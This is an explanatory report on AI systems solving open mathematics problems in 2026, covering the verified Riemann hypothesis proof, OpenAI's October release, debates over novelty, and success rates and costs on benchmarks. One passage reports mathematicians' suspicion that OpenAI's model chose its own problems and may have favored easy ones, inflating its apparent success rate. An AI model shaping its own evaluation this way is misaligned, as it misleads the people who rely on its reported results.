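On the same day, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean jointly certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and said they had "full confidence" in it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they used several checkers, including two formally proven never to accept an incorrect argument. They also exported the proof into a form that can't run as a program, in case the original files contained malicious code. These separate checks make it very unlikely that a bug like the one Trail of Bits found let a false proof through.

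The joint statement names only the Riemann hypothesis itself. Rubinstein's checks also cover the generalised version.

### A shorter proof and an unfinished explanation

Alpöge said his code was "full of garbage" and suspected that much of it was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. He also posted a longer version, about 300,000 lines, meant to be easier to read.

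Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day. The theorem statements were identical to the originals, and six different kernels accepted the proof. Sutherland got the same result on his own machines. The compact proof is less than three times as long as LeanMarathon's code for seven theorems about Erdős problems, so a determined team could read it, though it is still written for a proof checker.

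Rubinstein has started to write an explanation in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His second draft, from 22 November, is 265 pages long. It proves two estimates and derives the Riemann hypothesis from them and one main inequality, which the draft does not prove. The inequality puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. Rubinstein reduces it to 13 hypotheses written in classical language, but the draft proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for some of its inputs. The draft alone is therefore not a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

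Some mathematicians think Alpöge should have waited until he could explain the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released something he didn't fully understand. An earlier paper from his work with Claude was also hard to read. In August he announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that complex numbers can serve as consistent coordinates on it. Quanta Magazine reports that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the accompanying paper of nearly 100 pages "so poorly written".

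Terence Tao said that, as of November 2026, "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, thinks it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Mathematicians can already use the result, because any theorem proved on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true no longer needs that assumption.

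The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable journal or similar outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December no paper had been published, so the two years had not begun. The rules allow several people to share a prize but don't mention AI, and the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that they were "drawn up in a pre-AI era". Even if every expert accepts the proof, the institute will have to decide whether a person who guided a model to it has earned the prize.

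### Other claims, and where the cases stand

People have also claimed AI breakthroughs on the Kakeya conjecture, the proposition that a Kakeya set must have the same dimension as the space containing it.

In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that computers can't solve certain logic puzzles much faster than by trying nearly every combination. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker result than its paper, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) says the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review.

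The table shows how the main cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Human guidance | Checking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | OpenAI staff tested the model on the problem | Nine mathematicians, then researchers who reused the ideas | Disproved; best arrangement unknown |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Alpöge worked with Claude; his share is unclear | Direct calculation within a day | Disproved |
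| Astra's ten results (August) | People helped prepare the manuscripts | Lean certificates produced by Astra | Public; OpenAI vouches for them |
| Share of zeta zeros on the line (August) | A request and encouragement | Anthropic mathematicians, two outside experts, Lean | Overtaken by the November proof |
| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | A team coordinated about 10,000 agents; source of the approach disputed | Lean proof that differs from the paper | Claimed; less certain than Riemann |
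| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | Unclear | Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than in OpenAI's paper | Claimed; independent review planned |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge chose the approach; Claude supplied crucial steps | Several independent proof checkers, run by several groups | Formally verified; explanation unfinished, prize undecided |

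## Are the results new ideas or combinations of known ones?

An AI system can solve a famous problem by recombination, which means combining techniques that mathematicians already had. Frontier work uses an idea, object or method that isn't in the literature to solve a problem that known techniques hadn't solved. The difference matters for a phase transition because a system limited to recombination might solve many problems quickly and then slow down once it had used up the combinations that work.

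### From finding an answer to creating a theory

Many results fall somewhere between copying an old proof and founding a new subject. This table divides the range into five steps.

| Step | Example | What the solver supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a solution | GPT-5 found a published answer to Erdős Problem 339 | A good search |
| Applying a standard technique | The pentagon trick for coloured lines | The insight that a known method fits |
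| Carrying a technique into a distant field | An OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to disprove the unit-distance conjecture | A connection nobody had made work |
| Inventing a lemma or construction | A lemma about circuits in OpenAI's October release | A new tool for a familiar kind of problem |
| Creating a new concept or theory | Évariste Galois's use of groups to study equations | A new kind of object |

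The pentagon trick avoids single-coloured triangles in Erdős Problem 183. Two colours are enough for five points if we make the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue. For 25 points, we replace each corner with a group of five, colour the lines between groups as before, and use two new colours inside the groups. Each further pair of colours multiplies the number of points by 5, so 18 colours are enough for a million points, while splitting the points in half each time would take 20.

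In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) mentions this trick while recalling his own work on the problem. Repeating any one pattern in this way gives only exponential growth in the number of points, so the faster growth that Astra proved requires a series of better and better patterns.

The circuit lemma comes from *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a search for new ideas in OpenAI's October manuscripts. A circuit passes its inputs through simple AND and OR gates, and researchers want to prove that some tasks need a huge number of gates. The lemma is roughly that fixing some inputs at random turns a formula with short clauses into a weighted sum of simpler formulas. The expected total weight has a bound that doesn't depend on how many clauses the original formula had. OpenAI's manuscript used the lemma for circuits with three layers of gates. Xie claims to have extended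 the method to any fixed number of layers, three or more, and says the proof will follow in a separate paper.

Galois's work shows how a new concept can differ from a new tool. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula built from roots solves every equation of degree five. Yet the fifth root of 2 is a solution of *x*⁵ = 2, while no formula built from roots gives the solutions of *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0. Galois explained the difference by studying the rearrangements of an equation's solutions that preserve the algebraic relations between them. These rearrangements form a group, and mathematicians later studied groups as a subject of their own.

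Most of the early AI results contained little that was new. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) says people could at first laugh them off because many of the answers were already in the literature. By May, however, he had watched ChatGPT produce a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour without serious mathematical help from him.

It can be hard to judge how new the ideas in a particular solution are. Nature (2026) reports that ChatGPT's solution to Erdős Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers where no number divides another, used a strategy that surprised specialists. But an old idea may also surprise specialists if they haven't read the paper it came from.

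### Why recombination might have a ceiling

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that recombination differs in kind from frontier work. The first premise is that current systems search among combinations of learned moves, which range from named theorems to loose fragments of informal reasoning. The second is that such a search requires specifying in advance what kind of thing to look for. AlphaEvolve, for example, can look for a high-scoring network because its user has asked for a network.

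But some mathematics began when somebody proposed a new kind of object. Alan Turing's 1936 paper modelled a clerk following a rulebook as a mathematical object, now called a Turing machine. Nobody had given Turing a list of possible definitions of computation to choose from. If Gangloff's premises are right, more computing power makes a system's search more thorough but never extends it to new kinds of object, so the system will never reach some mathematics, however long it runs.

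Gangloff finds a similar divide in work that connects distant fields. In 2021 a machine-learning model found a strong correlation between two sets of numbers that describe knots, one from algebra and one from geometry. People could already calculate both sets, so the model only had to find the pattern. A mathematician then had to construct the theorem that explained it.

Gangloff infers the premise about recombination from a pattern and doesn't claim to have proved it. Nearly all the headline results from systems that chose what to search for were examples or counterexamples. A small study also found that language models relied on many narrow rules of thumb for arithmetic instead of a general procedure. This gives the premise some support, but arithmetic is very different from research.

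The premise about search fits AlphaEvolve better than it fits a language model writing prose or Lean. Such a model can write any definition that people can, including the definition of a group. Gangloff concedes that every new definition is, at some level, built from existing ones. New concepts would then be among the texts the model could produce. Finding them would be enormously difficult, since even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, but the difference between new ideas and combinations of known ones would be one of degree.

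Gangloff answers that one can see a practice without recognising that it is worth turning into a mathematical object. That seems right, but such recognition is a matter of judgement, and a model's judgement could improve gradually.

One of Gangloff's own examples shows how hard it is to draw the line. Gerhard Frey noticed that if Fermat's equation *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ had a solution, the curve

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ)

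should lack a property called modularity, which mathematicians expected every curve of its type to have. Gangloff treats this as the creation of a new object that no search would have found. Yet it is an elliptic curve, a type that mathematicians had studied for generations, so it looks more like a new member of an old category.

Gangloff calls the argument "a bet that could lose". It would lose if larger-scale search alone produced a new basic concept, or if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable because of its consequences. Gangloff knew of no such case in August 2026.

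### How far recombination could go

One reply to Gangloff is that most human mathematics also recombines known ideas, and that enough recombination might solve even the hardest problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) discuss a lecture by Terence Tao and write that applying or recombining known results can amount to legitimate research-level mathematics.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem partly supports the reply. Frey proposed the curve, Kenneth Ribet proved that it would not be modular, and Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved enough about modularity to rule such a curve out. The theorem followed from combining these results. But Wiles needed new methods for his part, so the example doesn't show that recombination alone was enough.

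Even if recombining known ideas is enough in principle, it may take far too many attempts. If a proof needs 20 steps and each step has ten plausible moves, there are 10²⁰ routes to try. A mathematician who can reliably discard eight of the ten moves at each step has only about a million routes left. Gowers believes that experienced mathematicians have a "nose" for which moves to discard, and that models so far make up for a weaker one with wide knowledge and speed.

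His evidence is informal. Experts who read a model's solution often tell him that they were amazed at first, then realised that a suitable colleague could have found it with the right small hint. When he discusses open problems with GPT 5.6 Pro, he often receives a claimed reduction to a narrower question. This seems promising at first, but less so after five such replies without obvious progress.

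Gowers also gives reasons why better judgement might not come automatically. Models learn mostly from finished proofs, which leave out the dead ends, and a model that can try everything has less need to choose well. He suggests training could penalise a model for exploring too many dead ends.

Gangloff cites Gowers as independent support, but they disagree about what models will be able to do. Gowers thinks models may well develop instincts as good as a mathematician's within a year or two, and he doesn't claim there is anything they will never do.

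### Comparing AI and human papers

If AI systems mainly connect known ideas, this might be visible in their write-ups. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compares AI accounts of 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems, which include the unit-distance conjecture, Navier–Stokes with a force, and several of Astra's August results.

Ding trained text classifiers on other research papers to score six features. One classifier, for example, learned to distinguish papers that present methods from papers that announce results. Ding then matched each AI account with up to five human papers of similar length on the same problem. This gave 31 comparisons, which Ding weighted so that each problem counted equally. A difference of 1 in the table means the AI accounts scored one standard deviation higher than the human papers on the same problem.

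| Feature of the text | AI minus human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to resolve the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connects different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Explains methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |
| States assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raises further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Generalises the result | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |

The higher score for connecting fields is what we would expect from systems that are good at applying techniques from one subject to another. No difference changed direction when Ding left out any single problem.

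But these differences between the texts reveal little about how anyone found the results. The human papers came before the AI solutions, so most people writing them had no full solution to report and had more reason to discuss what remained open. A company announcing a breakthrough also has reason to emphasise that it solved the problem. People helped prepare some of the AI manuscripts, and Ding had complete original AI texts for only five of the problems.

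None of the six classifiers measures whether a connection between fields was new. Given one paper that connects fields and one that doesn't, the classifier for such connections gives the connecting paper the higher score about 85% of the time. The other five choose the right paper at least 92% of the time in the equivalent test for what they detect.

The small difference in generality doesn't quite match the experience of Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and is among the most active contributors to Thomas Bloom's website. He told Quanta Magazine that many of the ideas in his recent papers came from AI, but that the proofs he writes are simpler and more general than ChatGPT's. His reworking may hide some of the difference between AI and human mathematics in the finished papers.

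### Looking for new ideas in OpenAI's October release

Xie examined the mathematics more directly. OpenAI's release of 6 October began with 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Xie chose 38 families because their problems were prominent. An AI system read each family, usually picked out up to three devices that seemed important to the proof, and looked for earlier versions in the literature. It then graded each device as new, a new combination, an incremental change or unclear.

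Several techniques appear to be new. One is in a claimed proof that we need at least six colours to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The proof shows that if such a colouring exists with a given number of colours, then a well-behaved one exists with the same number, which is much easier to rule out. The only finite network it uses is a small standard one called the Moser spindle.

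Many other proofs apply established methods in new settings. One is a claimed proof that Thompson's group *F* is not amenable, which means roughly that there is no fair way to average over its elements. It uses a rule, taken from a 1983 theorem, that moves every point of an infinite-dimensional ball by at least some fixed distance without stretching distances too much. If *F* were amenable, averaging would produce a point that the rule hardly moves, which is impossible. Xie's table lists this as a new use, leaning towards new, so a proof can fall between two grades.

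Only one of the 38 families, about computation in fluid flows, is rated "incremental" overall. Most of the others have labels such as "new" or "combination leaning new". Because so many labels are mixed, Xie doesn't count the families in each grade. Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, which have shaped much of modern number theory and geometry. However, a search for up to three devices in each family could miss a theory that develops across several families.

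The verdicts are provisional because Xie later checked theorem statements and some supporting arguments but didn't repeat every literature search, and some families in the second group never had a fresh search. "New" therefore means only that the search found no precedent. For example, if half of 100 devices have a precedent and the search finds 80% of those precedents, 60 devices will count as new even though ten of them have precedents.

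The manuscripts don't always make their sources clear either. For one about charged particles moving close to the speed of light, the model's summary of its reasoning cites earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the manuscript doesn't mention that work. Xie also didn't run any of the Lean proofs, which matters because a clever device in a false proof may be worthless.

The 38 families are about a tenth of the release, and famous problems may require more new ideas than the rest, so the sample could make the whole release look more original than it is.

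### Does success depend on the type of problem?

Recombination might work well on some problems and hardly at all on others. Quanta Magazine says Erdős problems suit AI partly because most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been easier for language models than other subjects. It adds that the problems vary so much in difficulty that a system with uneven abilities is likely to solve some of them.

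The way Bloom organised the problems helped too. Erdős had scattered them over more than 1,000 papers, sometimes in ambiguous wording. Bloom collected them and worked out the most sensible version of each, which gave the AI companies a ready-made test. Some of the success on Erdős problems may therefore reflect how many people tried them.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. At least some of its failures seem to have come from how it approached a problem, not from missing techniques. Gangloff thinks prompting can bring out abilities a model already has but can't add a new kind of object to the search.

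Language models' successes have extended beyond the areas where Erdős worked, which suggests that subject is not the main limit. The Jacobian conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry and the Navier–Stokes problem to differential equations, while Xie's 38 families also include topology and mathematical physics. Many of the October claims still need independent checks, but the solved Jacobian conjecture alone shows that language models can succeed on a famous problem far from Erdős's main interests.

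Gowers considers another explanation, that models are especially good at finding counterexamples. By August, almost all the most famous problems they had solved had depended on finding an example or a counterexample. He doubts that the problems' logical form explains this, because finding a proof also involves looking for things, such as a helpful intermediate statement. He thinks a more likely reason is that wide knowledge and repeated attempts help with many ways of finding examples. For instance, a mathematician can try all the standard examples in turn, or choose an object at random and prove that it will probably work. Other ways, such as leaving an object partly unspecified and adding requirements as the proof develops, need more judgement.

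This pattern has weakened since August. Most of the 38 headline claims that Xie examined are general theorems, and the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many zeros. Gowers had also reasoned that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would produce "much more of a flood of results". OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts less than two months later. This doesn't prove that models have good judgement, though, because a company with enough computing power can produce that many by making a vast number of attempts.

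People had already stated each of the famous solved problems precisely. Such problems favour a system that searches for a known kind of answer, and give it little reason to propose a new concept unless the solution needs one. The lack of new theories may therefore partly reflect the tasks people set.

### What would separate the two views?

Recombining known ideas can settle more than neglected or minor problems, as the model's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture shows. Gangloff suggests that a new concept should be short and lead to results that nobody could prove before. Mathematicians have reused techniques related to the disproof, which partly fits that description, but the tools were already familiar in algebraic number theory.

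The Jacobian counterexample was new, but polynomial maps are a very old kind of object. Mathematicians can't yet tell whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a new concept or an extremely long combination of old ones, because they don't yet understand the crucial steps that Claude supplied. Alpöge chose the approach, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have found a promising route by itself. The proof is strong evidence that a person and a model together can solve one of the hardest problems, but much weaker evidence about what a model can do by recombination alone.

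A clearer case would be a model introducing a new kind of object without a person suggesting it, and mathematicians then using that object to prove theorems unrelated to the original problem. Gangloff would then have lost the bet. A proof that surprised Gowers as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him. The problem is to find how many points we can choose from an *n*-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction, wrapping around at the edges, without any three in a line. The solution lowered the upper bound from slightly below 3ⁿ/*n* to below 2.76ⁿ. The method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly found more uses for it.

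With today's models, an apparently original idea could always come from an obscure paper in the training data. Gowers suggests testing weaker models with limited access to the mathematical literature. For example, a model trained only on texts from before 2016 could try the cap-set problem. If it found the method used in the published solution, it could not have copied it from there.

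## How often do the systems succeed, and at what cost?

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a system fails. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model that the company began training on 28 August 2026 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. About two weeks later, OpenAI released results on several hundred. The model may have become much better in those two weeks, or OpenAI may have given it more problems. To tell which, we need the model's success rate, which is the share of attempted problems it solves at a stated budget.

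Astra's ten results from August have the same gap. OpenAI called them "a selection of ten results", and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. He understood the cost to be less than $2,000 per problem, but *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as giving roughly $2,000 as the total for finding all ten solutions. That total leaves out the failed attempts. At $200 per problem tried, the ten solutions would have cost $4,000 if OpenAI tried 20 problems and $400,000 if it tried 2,000.

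### Ten unpublished problems

We know the number of problems in First Proof, the February 2026 test, because everyone faced the same ten. They were hard but solvable. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them found solutions.

The organisers tried several public models themselves, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Sociable reports that the models confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but experts found only two of them correct.

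OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and claimed six solutions. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six, and Harvey (2026) put the total at five in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The rules required every mathematical idea to come from the AI, but the model worked alongside human mathematicians during a week-long sprint, so it is unclear how much of the work was the model's own.

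Even without that doubt, ten problems are too few to show that OpenAI's model was better than the public ones. A system with a 30% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would solve two or fewer of the ten about 38% of the time and five or more about 15% of the time. The same system could therefore fairly easily get either score.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, runs two tests on problems that nobody had solved when it chose them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the rules of one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, at its launch in July. Each model gets four runs at each problem. It can search the web and produce up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run.

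Each problem comes with a purpose-built program that checks proposed solutions. One problem, for example, is to find a curve with a special kind of point on it, and the program can check any proposed curve. A mathematician must also confirm a solution before it counts towards a model's headline score. The test sorts problems into tiers of significance, so that a minor success doesn't look like a major one.

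According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, only OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs so far. OpenAI can therefore test candidate solutions as often as it likes, and we couldn't use a solution it found this way to estimate how often a model succeeds in four runs.

The other test, FrontierMath Erdős, uses Lean and so can include general theorems. Thomas Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August. Adamczewski and Bloom required each to be a problem whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimates that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the test.

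Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%). The other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget.

The requirement for a Lean proof probably lowers these scores. The model's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical writing, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relies on. A model could find a correct proof of one of the 68 conjectures and then spend the rest of its $300 trying to translate it into Lean.

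### What repeated attempts cost

Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts at the same problems, often with a larger budget and a different setup. Astra solved five of the problems across all attempts.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
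| The remaining 63 | 0 of 172 | – |

In total, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had really had a 7% chance, the probability of all six attempts on Problem 74 succeeding would have been about one in seven million. Some of these problems are clearly within Astra's reach and many others probably aren't, but a few of the 63 may be solvable with more attempts. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

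The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five, or more than $44,000 each. The additional $200,000 therefore bought only three more solutions, at about $67,000 each. That may still be cheap for a result worth publishing in a good journal, but it is far more than the cost of a successful attempt.

If Epoch AI had published only the cheapest successful attempt at each problem, it could have reported that Astra solved five difficult Erdős problems for $1,586. Those attempts would be real, but the figure would leave out more than 99% of the spending. Without knowing what else OpenAI tried, we can't tell whether its $2,000 figure for the August results leaves out a similar share.

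### 372 families from 4,000 problems

OpenAI's October release is much larger than any of these tests. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of 6 October, reports that an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 4,000 problems were posed, according to the accompanying repository, and they yielded the 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

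Dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but families and problems are different units. If one family contains answers to three of the problems, it adds one to the numerator and three to the denominator, so the true rate would be higher than 9%. Counting manuscripts instead gives 18%, which is a worse estimate because a second proof of a theorem doesn't solve a second problem.

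The 372 families may also leave out some successes, since OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. They also include some partial successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the families as claimed full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. If we treat each family as one problem and count only the claimed full solutions, the success rate falls to about 6%.

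It also isn't clear who chose the 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians who spoke to Scientific American doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed them, and OpenAI didn't reply when the magazine asked. If the model helped choose the problems, it could have favored ones that suit its methods, which would raise its success rate without making it better at mathematics.

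Leech and colleagues also compare the release with a list of 500 open problems that AI systems rated as the most important in mathematics. The claimed proofs cover 90 of them, or 18%. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 500 its model attempted.

They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the model tried each problem once, it made about 11 attempts for every family. If failed attempts also cost as much as successful ones, each family cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. Failures may well cost more than successes, since a model can stop once it has found a proof.

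OpenAI says that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If so, the release was very different from the Navier–Stokes run, which used 10,000 agents. But the model isn't public, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims about single agents as "unverified" until other people can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI also says that two of the most prominent results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and a case of the Hodge conjecture, didn't follow the standard procedure, so we can learn little about them from the three-hour average.

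### Withdrawals and unchecked proofs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the revisions involved proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae reports that some of the errors had invalidated a paper's conclusions. Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for frontier mathematics.

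The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the error rate could be higher because specialists couldn't have read all 722 papers in a day. If they had read only 100 closely, the rate among those would be 17%. Many of the papers are also unpleasant to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so most can't be checked as quickly as the Jacobian conjecture counterexample.

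About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 families have a Lean proof and 216 don't. The table shows how the rate would change if some of the 216 turned out to be wrong, assuming all the Lean results are correct.

| Share of unformalised results that fail | Families left | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 372 | 9.3% |
| 10% | 350 | 8.8% |
| 25% | 318 | 8.0% |
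| 50% | 264 | 6.6% |
| All | 156 | 3.9% |

Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, the true figure is probably in the upper half of the table. Even if every unformalised result failed, the model would still have more than 150 results from a single release.

The failures may come in clusters, however, because some manuscripts rely on others. One contains a purported 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof depends on two other results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. An error in either could invalidate the proof, just as one sign error invalidated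 three papers.

The Lean results aren't completely reliable either. By 10 October nobody had confirmed that the coded statements matched the original problems. A Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the manuscript, as happened with Navier–Stokes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team found the mismatch, thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

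Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. He regards this as a normal part of open science. Unlike a total of 4,000, a list would let other mathematicians see how hard the failed problems were and which subjects they came from, and give the same problems to later models.

### Why the rates don't form a trend

Putting the results side by side shows how little the percentages have in common.

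| Set | Who chose the problems | Model | Budget | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, organisers' test | Eleven mathematicians | Several public models | Unclear | Experts | 2 of 10 |
| First Proof, OpenAI's attempt | The same mathematicians | Internal model, with human involvement | A week-long sprint | Experts | About 5 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom | GPT-6 Astra | $300 and 72 hours per problem | Lean | 2 of 68 |
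| The same, all attempts | Bloom | GPT-6 Astra | Over $220,000 in total | Lean | 5 of 68 |
| October release | Unclear | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 3 hours of Pro thinking per result | Lean for about 42% | 372 families from about 4,000 problems |

OpenAI's models scored about 50% in February, 3% in September and 9% in October. The problems differed in difficulty, so the drop after February doesn't show that the models got worse at mathematics. Somebody had recently solved the First Proof problems, whereas Bloom chose conjectures that nobody had resolved. Leech and colleagues similarly contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but that fall could mean that OpenAI moved on to harder problems.

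Similar success rates can be just as misleading. AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of its 353 Erdős problems and Astra solved 2.9% of Bloom's 68, but Bloom had picked his for their difficulty.

Comparisons between models are safer when the problems and budget are the same, as in FrontierMath Erdős. Even there, two solutions to none is a small difference when each model has only one attempt. Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 repeatedly, which shows that it can solve them reliably, but the other models might also have solved one of them on a second or third try.

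By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%), up from none in August. Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's release, which suggests that its unreleased model is considerably stronger than Astra, though the model may also have had more attempts or benefited from writing its proofs in prose first. The 17 aren't all separate problems. Three of the 68 conjectures concern the number of colours needed for the plane, one for each possible answer, so a single proof can settle more than one of them.

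These solutions will make later scores harder to interpret, because future models may learn them in training. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all the models on the rest. If it drops all 17, Astra's score on the remaining 51 will be zero. A later model that solves one of those 51 will score 2%, less than Astra's original 3%, even though it solved a problem that Astra didn't.

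## Has the overall rate of discovery risen?

The rate of discovery in mathematics has probably risen in 2026, though nobody can yet say by how much or whether the rise will last. AI successes alone can't establish a rise, because if a model solves 50 problems that people would have solved that year anyway, the field has made no extra discoveries. To measure the overall rate, we have to count all of a field's results, whether or not AI was used, and compare the total with earlier years.

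METR tried to do this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a note published on 14 August 2026 by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush. It is part of METR's *Notes*, a series of "rough/unpolished" research updates. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the results but think some mistakes probably remain.

### Looking for a change of slope

METR plotted the running total of discoveries over time and looked for places where the line gets steeper, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. If people went from solving two problems a year on some list to solving four, the line would become twice as steep. This method works even if nobody knows which solutions involved AI, which helps because people don't always disclose using it. However, a steeper line doesn't show that AI was the cause.

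The clearest change was in software security, where researchers look for flaws that an attacker could use. The last column below assumes the pace so far in 2026 continues for the rest of the year.

| Software | Flaws published in 2025 | Flaws published in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
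| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

The number of flaws that matter seems to have grown more slowly. METR cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. Attackers may take months to use a new flaw, so the second figure could still catch up.

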